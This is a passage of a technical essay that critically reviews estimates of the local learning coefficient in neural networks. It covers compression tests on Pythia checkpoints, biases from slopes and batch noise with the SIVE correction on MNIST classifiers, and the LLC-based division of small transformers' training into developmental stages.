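- If f₁ is the correct answer, the minimum is at w = 1. Near it, 1 − w⁸ is about 8(1 − w), so the loss is about 64(1 − w)² and λ = 1/2.

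At a tolerance of one in a million, 42% of the range of w implements the random table, while only about 0.0125% implements the identity. The random table is the more complex function, but it is much easier to specify on this machine.

The same preference affects the machine's answers on new data. Suppose the table agrees with f₁ on every training input. Both functions then fit the data equally well, so a uniform prior over w stays uniform. When w is below 0.5, which is half of its range, the table has more than 99.6% of the weight, so the machine will usually answer new inputs as the table does.

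Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network define its algorithm, more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They think it possible that for neural networks the LLC also reflects something about the task, but leave this to future work. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* sketched why it might. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four learns it, the spare unit leaves extra weights free to vary, which lowers the LLC. Targets that a small network can produce would then have low LLCs. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles the output of small networks. But he also said that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, and he disagreed with Murfet only about what the theory proves.

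The concession matters little for the ResNet-18 experiment, because every network had the same architecture and task. It matters more when comparing different architectures, because a lower LLC may only mean that a solution is more natural for one architecture than for another.

### Description length and compression

A measure of complexity relative to a model is naturally useful for data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture. The sender first describes a setting of the weights, then transmits the data in a code based on that network's predictions. Describing the weights more precisely makes the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code of this type whose length exceeds the ideal by the same λ log n and log log n terms as in the free energy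 formula, plus a bounded term. In the w⁸ example, the random table takes fewer bits to send because the receiver already has it as part of the architecture.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe theoretical weakness for language, and they suggest treating each chunk of training text as a single example.

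Their link to practical compression is less formal. Quantization rounds every weight to a grid with spacing h, so the grid cell around the trained weights has a volume of roughly h^d, where d is the number of weights. If this volume must be no larger than that of the low-loss region, each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the tolerated loss increase.

However, a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region. For the loss w₁², with w₂ free, the low-loss region at ε = 0.0001 is a strip 0.02 wide. The volume rule allows a square cell 0.1 wide, five times the width of the strip. When every weight has the same grid spacing, the steep direction determines that spacing, even though the flat direction would allow a coarser grid.

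To test the relationship, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a suite of language models with public checkpoints. They chose models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. At each checkpoint, they found the critical n_q, the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the loss increase within 0.5. A higher critical n_q means that the model is harder to compress. They also damaged the models in other ways:

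| Method | What it does | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, tuned range | Rounds weights within the range that gives the lowest loss | Critical n_q rises in a straight line over selected checkpoints |
| Quantization, full range | Rounds weights within a range set by the largest weight | Critical n_q rises, but the straight-line fits are worse |
| Factorization | Replaces some weight matrices with lower-rank approximations | Models mostly get harder to compress, but the 6.9-billion model levels off late in training |
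| Relative noise | Adds noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls, as expected |
| Absolute noise | Adds noise of the same size to every weight | No simple relation |
| Pruning | Removes random attention heads, then retrains for 1,000 steps | Results too irregular to compare |

For quantization with a tuned range, the straight-line fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the critical n_q (R² ≥ 0.98). But the fits left out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues also excluded all checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training appeared unstable. For the 14-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models, their quantization algorithm already failed at step 90,000.

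The formula is far from predicting how much compression is possible. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds, and an estimate of 500 would give less than one ten-millionth of a bit per weight for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A loss increase of 0.5 is also far from the small-ε limit, though smaller and larger tolerances gave similar curves. The straight line isn't quite what the formula predicts either, because the formula makes the number of bits, which is the logarithm of n_q, proportional to λ. Urdshals and colleagues describe the relationship as linear in n_q in one place and linear in bits in another, and both can look straight only over a narrow range.

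Urdshals and colleagues call the estimates unrealistic for networks of this size. They used nβ = 30 because the theoretically recommended temperature did not give stable results. They also varied the sampler's step size from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, so estimates for different models are not comparable. Within each model they kept the settings constant, hypothesizing that any distortion would then be similar at every checkpoint.

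### Is compression an independent check?

Urdshals and colleagues present compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates at this scale. This check is open to doubt, partly because both quantities generally rise during training. The researchers point out that the critical n_q gives similar curves whether it is plotted against the LLC estimate or the training step. A high R² is therefore weak evidence of a specific link, because two quantities that rise smoothly over time will usually be closely correlated. The smallest models could be more informative, since their LLC estimates did not rise smoothly.

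The two measurements also work similarly, since both move the weights and record how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues note that their estimator resembles older flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomized predictors. A typical measure adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the weights and subtracts the original loss from the average noisy loss. For small σ, the result is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian.

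The LLC estimator multiplies a similar difference by nβ and uses samples from the tethered posterior instead of Gaussian noise. These samples move less in directions where the loss rises steeply, so a few steep directions can't dominate the LLC estimate the way they can dominate the flatness measure. Lau and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the posterior around a degenerate minimum is not Gaussian.

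With a strong tether, the advantage largely disappears, because the LLC estimate becomes roughly a rescaled Hessian trace, as may have happened in the grokking experiments. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300. With a perfect sampler and nβ = 30, any direction with a curvature well below 10 then contributes about a twentieth of its curvature, as in a flatness measure. The effect of rounding also depends on the Hessian trace. A grid with spacing Δ produces errors with a variance of about Δ²/12, which raises a quadratic loss by about Δ²/24 times the trace. Higher curvature alone could therefore raise both the LLC estimate and the critical n_q, without any contribution from the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from flatness measures.

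The noise experiments are some evidence against this explanation. Absolute noise is the most direct test of the Hessian trace, and it had no simple relation to the LLC estimate. Urdshals and colleagues suggest this is because the size of the weights changes during training. A loss increase of 0.5 may also be too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

The compression results are evidence that, within a single training run, a higher LLC estimate goes with weights that need more precision. They are much weaker evidence that the estimates follow the true LLC. A better test would compare networks of the same architecture after the same amount of training, and check whether the LLC estimate predicts compressibility better than the Hessian trace does. The ResNet-18 networks would suit this test because their estimates differ even at the same point in training.

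## Networks in mid-training: one run, five different curves

Researchers mostly estimate the LLC at checkpoints saved during training, although the theory defines it only at a minimum of the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which tracks LLC estimates in small transformers, acknowledges that its checkpoints are typically not at a minimum. Far from a minimum, the sampler should move to weights with a lower loss, so it is surprising that the method works there at all. For simple losses, we can calculate the size of the resulting error.

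### What a slope does to the estimate

Suppose the loss around a checkpoint is a pure slope with gradient g and no curvature. The tethered distribution is then a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction, centred a distance nβ‖g‖/γ downhill from the checkpoint. Its average loss is nβ‖g‖²/γ below the reference loss, so a perfect sampler returns

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

At the recommended temperature for a million data points (nβ = 72,382), with γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.001, the estimate is about −52. This loss has no minimum, so the estimate depends only on the slope and the settings.

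To add curvature, suppose the loss in one direction is ½w² and the checkpoint sits at w = 0.1, where the gradient is 0.1 and the loss is 0.005 above its minimum. The sampler moves down to the minimum and then fluctuates around it. The estimate is roughly ½ minus nβ times that 0.005 difference in loss. With the same settings, this gives an estimate of −361, while the true λ at the nearby minimum is ½.

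In a real network, positive contributions from other directions can mask the errors. If those contributions add up to 500, the total is about 140, which looks plausible. The estimate would then rise toward 500 as training brought the loss down by the last 0.005, even if the degeneracy of the surrounding region didn't change. A curve can therefore rise just because the network is approaching a minimum.

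A stronger tether limits the sliding, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* reports stable estimates throughout training with "sufficient localization". Stable estimates can still be wrong. Once the tether is strong enough to outweigh the loss in every direction, the estimate is approximately

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/2γ)·(tr H − 2nβ‖g‖²)

where tr H is the trace of the Hessian. A larger γ shrinks the whole expression but can't change its sign. Lowering nβ does reduce the relative weight of the slope, by a factor of about 2,400 between 72,382 and 30. But what remains is a rescaled Hessian trace, as in the grokking experiments. The hackathon team's method of sampling at right angles to the gradient removes the slope only at the checkpoint itself.

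*Loss Landscape Degeneracy* also suggests, more optimistically, that the estimate may describe a different loss function, for which the current weights are at a critical point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) develops this idea for models that predict sequences. It breaks the data into modes, roughly statistical patterns of varying strength, and defines an effective loss that counts only some of them. Under certain technical assumptions, LLC estimation cannot distinguish the effective loss from the full one. If the effective loss covers the patterns a network has already learned, a checkpoint is more likely to be a minimum of it than of the full loss. The paper presents this as a partial answer and does not prove that real checkpoints are such minima.

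### Using the variance instead of a reference loss

Much of the trouble comes from subtracting the checkpoint's loss. Under the volume law, the scaled excess loss has a variance of λ as well as a mean of λ, and the usual estimator uses the mean. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, used the variance:

λ̂ = (nβ)²·Var[Lₙ(w)]

Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so this formula needs no reference loss. Imai proved that its estimate converges to the learning coefficient as n grows, under the standard assumptions of singular learning theory and with β proportional to 1/log n. In simulations with a mixture of two Gaussians, where the true value is 0.75, the average estimate fell from 0.835 with 50 data points to 0.764 with 1,000. Imai also tested reduced-rank regression, which is equivalent to a linear network with one hidden layer. All 15 average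 estimates were within 2.5% of the exact values, which ranged from 5.5 to 17.5.

A slope still affects the variance. For the purely linear loss above, Imai's variance formula gives +52 where the usual formula gives −52. But in the curved example it gives 0.50 instead of −361, because the losses vary by the right amount once the sampler has reached the bottom. Slopes mainly distort the variance in directions with curvature below about γ/(nβ), where the tether, rather than the loss, stops the sampler. When Imai's formula works, its estimate applies to the bottom that the sampler reached, which may be some distance from the checkpoint.

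The variance is also harder to measure. If λ = 1,000, about 10 independent draws are enough to estimate the mean to within 1%, but estimating the variance that precisely takes about 20,000. Occasional bad samples also distort the variance more than the mean, because the variance squares their deviations. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) shows a run on a mixture of four Gaussians in which the sampler briefly strayed, and Imai's formula gave 4.07 when the true value was 1.25.

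Their own formula gave 1.59 on the same run. It is

λ̂ = (WBIC − n·Tₙ)/log n

where WBIC is the average of n·Lₙ at β = 1/log n. The empirical loss Tₙ is the loss of a combined prediction, averaged over the posterior at β = 1, and it replaces the reference loss. On a mixture of two Poisson distributions, both methods came within 0.01 of the true value on average, but the variance of Takio and Suzuki's estimates was only a quarter of that of Imai's.

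Takio and Suzuki tested only small statistical models and sampled their whole parameter space. To use their formula on a network in mid-training, one would have to add a tether, and the slope would then be a serious problem. At β = 1 the sampler moves much farther downhill than at β = 1/log n, so a tethered version of their formula would return at least 670 for the linear loss above.

### Subtracting the batch noise

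Imai's formula assumes that the loss at every sampled point is exact, so the noise in SGLD's batch losses adds to the variance. In the earlier example with batches of 512 and a standard deviation of 1 between examples, the noise would add about 10 million to the estimate. A longer chain would not reduce this error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated variance.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, corrects for the noise by evaluating each sampled point repeatedly. The method is called SIVE, for shift-invariant variance estimator:

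1. At each sampled point, compute the loss on N fresh batches.
2. Record the average of these N losses and their variance s².
3. Compute the variance of the averages across all sampled points.
4. Subtract the mean of s²/N, and multiply the result by (nβ)².

The points differ in their true losses, but repeated evaluations of one point differ only through noise, so the within-point variance shows how much to subtract. The analysis of variance uses the same subtraction. Cai proves that, for any given set of sampled points, the result is on average equal to the scaled variance of their true losses. The proof requires the evaluation batches to be independent of one another and of the batches that move the sampler, so it doesn't cover the usual practice of reusing gradient batches.

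This guarantee doesn't cover whether the sampler visited the right points. The result can also be negative by chance when N is small, and replacing negative values with zero biases the average upward. In one of Cai's tests where negative values were replaced with zero, the average was 1.83 for N = 2 and between 0.37 and 0.53 for larger N.

### Two losses with known answers

Cai tested the estimators on two losses, u² and u²v², which both have λ = ½ at the origin. The sampler used exact gradients, with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25. Cai added an unknown constant to the recorded losses, along with random noise of standard deviation 0.002, and evaluated each point 64 times. The table compares the averages of five runs with what a perfect sampler would return:

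| Estimate | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perfect sampler, mean formula | 0.500 | 0.430 |
| Perfect sampler, variance formula | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| Mean, with the exact minimum and no noise | 0.528 | 0.398 |
| Mean, with the lowest recorded loss as reference | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance without correction | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| SIVE | 0.576 | 0.431 |

Noise makes two of the estimators much too high. The lowest of many noisy losses is about 0.001 below the true minimum, and multiplying this gap by 10,000 adds about 10 to the estimate. Noise also adds 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, and SIVE removes almost exactly that amount.

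The remaining error for u² comes mostly from the finite step size, which makes the sampler spread out slightly too far. This raises the mean by about 5%, to 0.526. The variance formula squares this factor, so its expected value is 0.554. Larger steps distort the variance much more than the mean. On u²v², steps ten times as long gave 0.52 with the mean formula but 3.1 with SIVE (standard deviation 4.9 between runs).

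For u²v², even a perfect sampler falls about 14% short of the true value. The cause is the same slow logarithm that delayed convergence in the volume calculation for this loss. With the tether centred on the origin, Cai's approximation for the mean formula is

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58)

With γ = 0.25, nβ would have to be around 10⁴¹ for the estimate to come within 0.01 of ½, and no practical amount of data or sampling could achieve this. SIVE's 0.431 is close to the 0.425 that the variance formula should give at this temperature, but the standard deviation between its runs is 0.096, so the comparison is imprecise.

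### Five curves from the same samples

Cai then trained five small three-layer networks to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, using 100 epochs of plain stochastic gradient descent. At every checkpoint, Cai ran five chains with nβ = 10,000 and evaluated each sampled point on 512 batches of 64 images. The tether's reach, 1/√γ, equaled the root-mean-square size of the network's weights.

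This tether is too weak to keep the sampler in a small neighbourhood of the checkpoint. At the checkpoints Cai examined in detail, the sampler moved almost exactly as far as it would have if the loss had no effect. The weights of a typical sampled network therefore differed from their checkpoint values by about the typical size of a weight. When started from untrained networks with a loss of 2.30, the sampler reached an average loss of about 0.75, so it was partly training them.

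The same samples give five different curves, depending on the formula and the reference loss:

| Curve | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, checkpoint's loss as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean, lowest loss on the path as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean, lowest loss on the final path as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance without correction | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
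| SIVE | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, two curves rise and three fall. The usual LLC estimate, in the first row, rises because the training loss falls by 0.053 while the average sampled loss falls by only 0.041. The third row subtracts the same number at every checkpoint, so it follows the average sampled loss.

The second row gives little information beyond the fourth. At all three epochs, its value is about four times the square root of the uncorrected variance. In a network with many directions, the sampler almost never comes near the bottom in all of them at once, so the lowest recorded loss is only a few standard deviations below the average. For a minimum with λ = 1,000, a perfect sampler making 10,000 independent draws would give an estimate of only about 120 if the lowest recorded loss were used as the reference.

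The last two rows differ only in the noise correction, which changes the direction of the curve. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise contribution fell by 290, which hid a rise of 48 in the corrected variance. In all five networks, the corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28 to 39% by the end of training.

The correction was less necessary here than it would be on a larger dataset. Each sampled point required 512 × 64 = 32,768 image evaluations. Evaluating all 60,000 training images would have taken less than twice as much computation and left no noise to subtract.

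The curves should differ somewhat even at a minimum. If the tether reduces a direction's contribution to half its full share under the mean formula, it reduces it to a quarter under the variance formula. Disagreement about whether the LLC is rising or falling is more serious, because researchers often trust the order of LLC estimates more than their values. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) takes this position, though it lists as a limitation that checkpoints are unlikely to be minima. In Cai's networks, the usual estimate rose from 155 at epoch 20 to 253 at epoch 40, while SIVE fell from 212 to 180. Both estimates were positive throughout, so avoiding negative values is not enough to make the order reliable.

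### Changing the tether and removing the slope

Cai repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with the tether's reach halved, doubled and quadrupled. The reach is 1/√γ, so doubling it divides γ by four.

| Reach, relative to typical weight size | SIVE, epoch 40 | SIVE, epoch 100 | Change in SIVE | Change in uncorrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 70 | +6 | −346 |
| 1 | 180 | 228 | +48 | −242 |
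| 2 | 463 | 564 | +101 | −8 |
| 4 | 840 | 894 | +53 | +76 |

The corrected variance fell between epochs 1 and 40 in all 20 combinations of network and tether and rose afterwards in 19, so the turn is not specific to one tether strength. But the value at epoch 40 varies 13-fold across the table, so no row can be taken as the network's LLC. At the weakest tether, the average uncorrected variance also rises, so the correction no longer reverses the direction.

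To check whether the slope at the checkpoint caused the turn, Cai computed the full training gradient g there and subtracted the linear trend g·(w − w*) from the loss at each sampled point. This removed the late rise. With the original tether, the variance of the remaining loss fell by 65 on average and rose in only two of the five networks. At the other tether strengths, the average fall was between 45 and 9,000.

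This does not prove that the slope produced the turn. The sampled points are so far from the checkpoint that the gradient at the checkpoint predicts their loss poorly, and subtracting a poor linear prediction can add variation instead of removing it. At the original tether strength, the rise of 48 is the sum of a fall of 65 in the remaining variance, a fall of 167 in the variance of the linear trend, and a rise of 280 from the covariance between the two. Cai therefore treats the subtraction as a diagnostic and does not claim that SIVE measures curvature or the true LLC.

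The experiment is good evidence that the reference loss and batch noise can determine whether a curve rises or falls, but weaker evidence that the corrected curve shows a real change inside the network. The average training and test losses both fell between epochs 40 and 100, and Cai identifies no structural change around epoch 40 that could explain the turn. The work is a single-author preprint on one small architecture, and Cai states that generative AI helped with the derivations, code and text, but not with generating the data. The formulas for linear and quadratic losses are easy to verify by hand, but the MNIST result needs replication on networks whose development researchers already understand.

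Another approach changes the loss function so that every checkpoint is a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby weights using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When the divergence compares each nearby network's predictions with the checkpoint's own, it is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so no nearby weights can have a lower loss. The method also works without a tether and needs few samples for a reasonable estimate. Unlike the LLC, however, it measures how freely the weights can change without altering the network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is accurate.

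## A two-layer language model divided into stages

Researchers know more about how small transformers develop than about how Cai's digit classifiers do, so an LLC curve is easier to check on a transformer. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and four colleagues estimate the LLC of two transformers throughout training and divide training into stages at the points where the curve levels off. They then look for changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure that match these stages. The paper, first released in 2024 and published in final form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, is the main evidence that LLC estimates can reveal developmental stages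 in a language model.

The claims became more cautious between the two versions. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a forum post that accompanied the first version, the team wrote that the stages "can be discovered in a model- and data-agnostic way". In the published paper, they call the results "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked, and they present the two networks as case studies.

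### The model and the sampler settings

The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each. It has no MLP layers, the layers of ordinary neurons that most transformers also contain. It has 3,355,016 parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They chose this architecture because Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and their colleagues had already described the structures that form in it.

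The estimate at each checkpoint used 20 chains of 200 steps, with batches of 100 texts, a step size of 0.001, γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. Estimating the whole curve took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 to train the model.

The theoretically recommended nβ is n/log n, which is about 324,000 for 5 million training texts. Such a high nβ requires very small steps, and therefore larger batches and longer chains. The researchers instead replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives an nβ of 21.7, about 1/15,000 of the recommended value. They justify this choice by experience rather than by a theorem. They did not follow the same rule for their second network, where it gives 148 but they used 66.7.

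Their tuning guide recommends the weakest tether that keeps chains from escaping and the largest β, up to 1/log n, at which the chains still converge. They tried a grid of combinations on final checkpoints, then tested the chosen values on some earlier checkpoints, because chains can diverge there with settings that work at the end of training. They judged the combinations from LLC traces, which plot the running estimate along a chain, but as with the sweeps described earlier, a stable estimate may still be wrong.

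The researchers also reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so the sampler always receives the same batches and injected noise. On the second network, this made the LLC curve smoother without changing its overall shape. A smooth curve produced this way therefore does not show that each estimate is precise.

With these settings, a direction in the earlier quadratic example contributes half its full share of the estimate when its curvature is 100/21.7, or about 4.6. (The update printed in the paper halves the tether's pull, which would lower this threshold to 2.3.) If most directions have much lower curvature, the estimate is close to a rescaled Hessian trace, as may have happened in the grokking experiments. The chains are at least long enough for such a strong tether, since even a nearly flat direction reaches 63% of its eventual contribution in about 10 steps.

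### How the rule finds boundaries

A developmental stage is a stretch of training between two plateaus of the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues find the plateaus as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve, using a Gaussian process, to the LLC estimates.
2. Calculate the slope of this curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, which happens at a peak or a trough.
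4. Also mark a boundary where the slope comes close to zero without crossing it. The size of the slope must be at a local minimum there and below a chosen tolerance.

The rule is based on an analogy with the sudden switches of a Bayesian posterior, and its precedent was the staircases in the toy autoencoder. In larger networks, the researchers expect more gradual changes, with only brief pauses between them.

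Applied to the language model, the rule gives five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Matching change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and learns common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Forms previous-token heads |
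| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Forms induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

Late changes are easier to see on a logarithmic time scale. The estimate rose only a quarter as fast per thousand steps in LM4 as in LM2, but each time the number of steps doubled, it rose by about 8 in LM2 and about 9 in LM4.

On the same scale, the loss curve changes little at the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps. The loss fell by an average of 0.43 per doubling in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4, while the LLC estimate rose, fell and rose again. The LLC curve therefore contains information that would be hard to get from the loss curve, but this comparison doesn't show whether that information concerns the model's internal structure.

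### From word pairs to induction heads

The boundary at 900 steps has the strongest support. The simplest useful way to predict text is to learn which token most often follows the current one, which requires only the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). Hoogland and colleagues measured how closely the model's predictions matched the bigram frequencies in its training data. The match was closest around step 900, when the predictions were 0.3 nats (about 0.43 bits) from the best possible score.

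At about the same time, the model began to use its positional embedding, a set of learned numbers that encode each token's position in the text. Setting these numbers to zero barely changed the loss before the boundary but raised it afterwards. During LM2, the model also became much better at completing common phrases of three or four tokens, such as the tokens that make up "Linux" or "Python". To check that this was not just a general improvement, the researchers compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common phrases with the loss at the same position in ordinary text.

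LM3 and LM4 concern the induction circuit, a pair of steps that lets a model repeat sequences from earlier in the same text. Suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears, a previous-token head in the first layer records at the position of "urs" that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the position with that record and predicts its token, "urs", as the next token. The model can do this even for a name that wasn't in its training data.

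The researchers tested both kinds of head on sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of common phrases doesn't help. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. During LM4, two second-layer heads increasingly attended to the correct earlier position when a token was repeated. The appendix says this position is the repeated token's first occurrence, but that is probably a slip, because an induction head should attend to the token after it. The model's loss at the 500th token also fell relative to its loss at the 50th, which shows that it was making better use of earlier tokens.

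These results support the order of the stages better than their exact boundaries. The two first-layer heads kept developing through LM3 and LM4, and some first-layer heads already attended more to previous tokens during LM2. The second-layer heads began to read from the first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before the induction circuit had any measurable effect on attention patterns or predictions. The circuit therefore began forming before the boundary at 6,500 steps.

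### The fall in the third stage

Nobody has fully explained why the estimate falls in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible. The theory behind the stages doesn't predict a fall. Both the loss and the LLC estimate were lower at the end of LM3 than at its start, so if the estimates are right, the later solution has a lower free energy for any amount of data, and a Bayesian posterior would not have favored the earlier solution first. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of Bayesian transitions only describe increases in the LLC, and they call a full account of the decreases an open problem.

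The fall is also small enough to have other causes. At a checkpoint that isn't a minimum, the slope of the loss lowers the estimate, and with these settings a gradient of length 0.58 would lower it by about 1.6. A change in the size of the weights can also shift the estimate without changing the true LLC, because the model uses layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers much as batch normalization does in ResNet-18.

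Random variation is a less likely explanation, because the researchers trained the model with five random seeds and LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run. But an error that depends on the sampler's settings could recur in all five.

### A smaller transformer that learns linear rules

The second network has 51,717 parameters in two layers, with four attention heads per layer as well as MLP layers. Each input sequence contains up to eight examples of a linear rule. In each example, x is a list of four random numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights in the sum are new for every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the earlier examples to predict the next y. Learning from the input without changing the network's parameters is called in-context learning.

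Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC with 10 chains of 5,000 steps each, the first 1,000 of them burn-in. They used a step size of 0.0003, γ = 13.3 and nβ = 66.7. The same boundary rule again gave five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Matching change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts values close to zero, whatever the examples |
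| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Stays fragile on large inputs, and more weights shrink toward zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

The first two boundaries are clearly visible in the loss. The LLC estimate is more informative in LR3 and LR4, when it falls by a total of 56 while the loss hardly changes. Repeated estimates with different sampler seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2, so these falls are too large to be sampling noise, but the rise in LR5 could be.

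Layer normalization rescales a signal, then multiplies each of its 64 components by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, even though the training method included no explicit penalty on the weights. The network then based its prediction on only a few components. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the estimate fell partly because the zeroed weights stopped many other parameters from affecting the output.

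A simplified count supports the conjecture for some layers but not for the last one. Suppose a normalization weight g multiplies a signal that then passes through m weights u₁, …, u_m in the next layer. The output depends only on the products gu₁, …, gu_m. If each product must have a particular non-zero value, these m conditions contribute m/2 to λ. If all the products must be zero, the single condition g = 0 is enough, and it contributes only ½. So when one normalization weight collapses to zero, λ falls by (m − 1)/2.

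In this network, each collapsed weight in a normalization layer that feeds a 64-neuron MLP layer could lower λ by up to 31.5. But the final normalization layer, where the collapse was strongest, feeds a single number, the predicted y, so m = 1 and the count predicts no fall. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layers, especially the normalization layer before the first attention block, and the estimate fell much further than in LR3. The count fits this timing, but it suggests that the fall in LR3 had another source.

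The stages also leave out some changes that the researchers found. At around 23,000 steps, in the middle of LR2, the network stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence but kept improving on the earlier ones. The trend in its response to unusually large inputs changed at about the same time. No LLC boundary falls between 1,000 and 40,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues say that the behaviour on extreme inputs may reveal further substages in LR2 and LR3.

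### Would the Hessian have been enough?

Hoogland and colleagues compared the regression transformer's LLC curve with two simpler measures of curvature, the trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalues. All three rose in the first part of LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature measures fell while the LLC estimate kept rising. All three then fell in the first part of LR3, until the curvature measures began to rise again at about step 120,000 while the LLC estimate kept falling. By the researchers' count, the curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

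This is good evidence that the LLC estimate for this network is not just a rescaled Hessian trace. The two can differ at these settings because a direction with a curvature of only 0.2 already contributes half its maximum to the estimate, and its contribution soon levels off at higher curvatures.

It is weaker evidence that the estimate detects the higher-order degeneracy that curvature misses. The earlier formula for a quadratic loss depends only on the curvatures, but its value can rise while the sum of the curvatures falls. Computing it from all of the trained network's curvatures would show how much of the LLC curve it can reproduce. The full Hessian of the regression transformer has about 2.7 billion entries, which would fit in the memory of a single large GPU.

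The comparison also covers only the regression transformer. It matters more for the language model, where the curvature threshold is 4.6 instead of 0.2, so the estimate is more likely to follow the trace.

Judging the Hessian by the one LLC boundary in four that it reveals also assumes that the LLC boundaries are the right ones. The curvature measures turned downward at about 20,000 steps, close to the changes in behaviour at 23,000 steps that the LLC stages miss. The Hessian would therefore do better if we scored both methods against changes in behaviour.

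Other curvature measures could be more informative than the trace and the largest eigenvalues. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies a transformer as it learns where to break lines of text. During this transition, the loss temporarily curves downward in one direction, a sign that the network is leaving a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The trace can hide a single negative curvature among many positive ones, and the largest eigenvalues don't include it. Such a direction would also lower an LLC estimate without making the network more degenerate. A simple check for one in LM3 would test whether this explains the fall in the estimate there.

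### How much the matches prove

Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes in the models that matched them. With enough measures, some will match by chance. Suppose an unrelated measure is equally likely to change direction at any point between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale. It has about a 7% chance of doing so within 20% of a given boundary. With ten such measures, the chance that at least one does is about 49%.

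The matches in the language model are more convincing than this calculation suggests. Earlier work had already identified bigram prediction and induction heads as important in this kind of model, which limited the researchers' choice of measures, and several measures change together at 900 steps. But the researchers did not specify in advance which measures they would use or how close to a boundary a change had to be to count as a match, so they had no recorded prediction that could have failed.

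The researchers also give no rate of false or missed boundaries. They found no significant change in stages LM5 or LR5. The rule split LM5 into further stages in three of the five language-model runs, but they draw no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. They say that their measures may have overlooked some changes, and that they expect only large-scale changes to affect the LLC enough to create separate stages. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they can account for any mismatch, because a boundary without a matching change might reflect something nobody measured, and a change without a boundary might have been too small.

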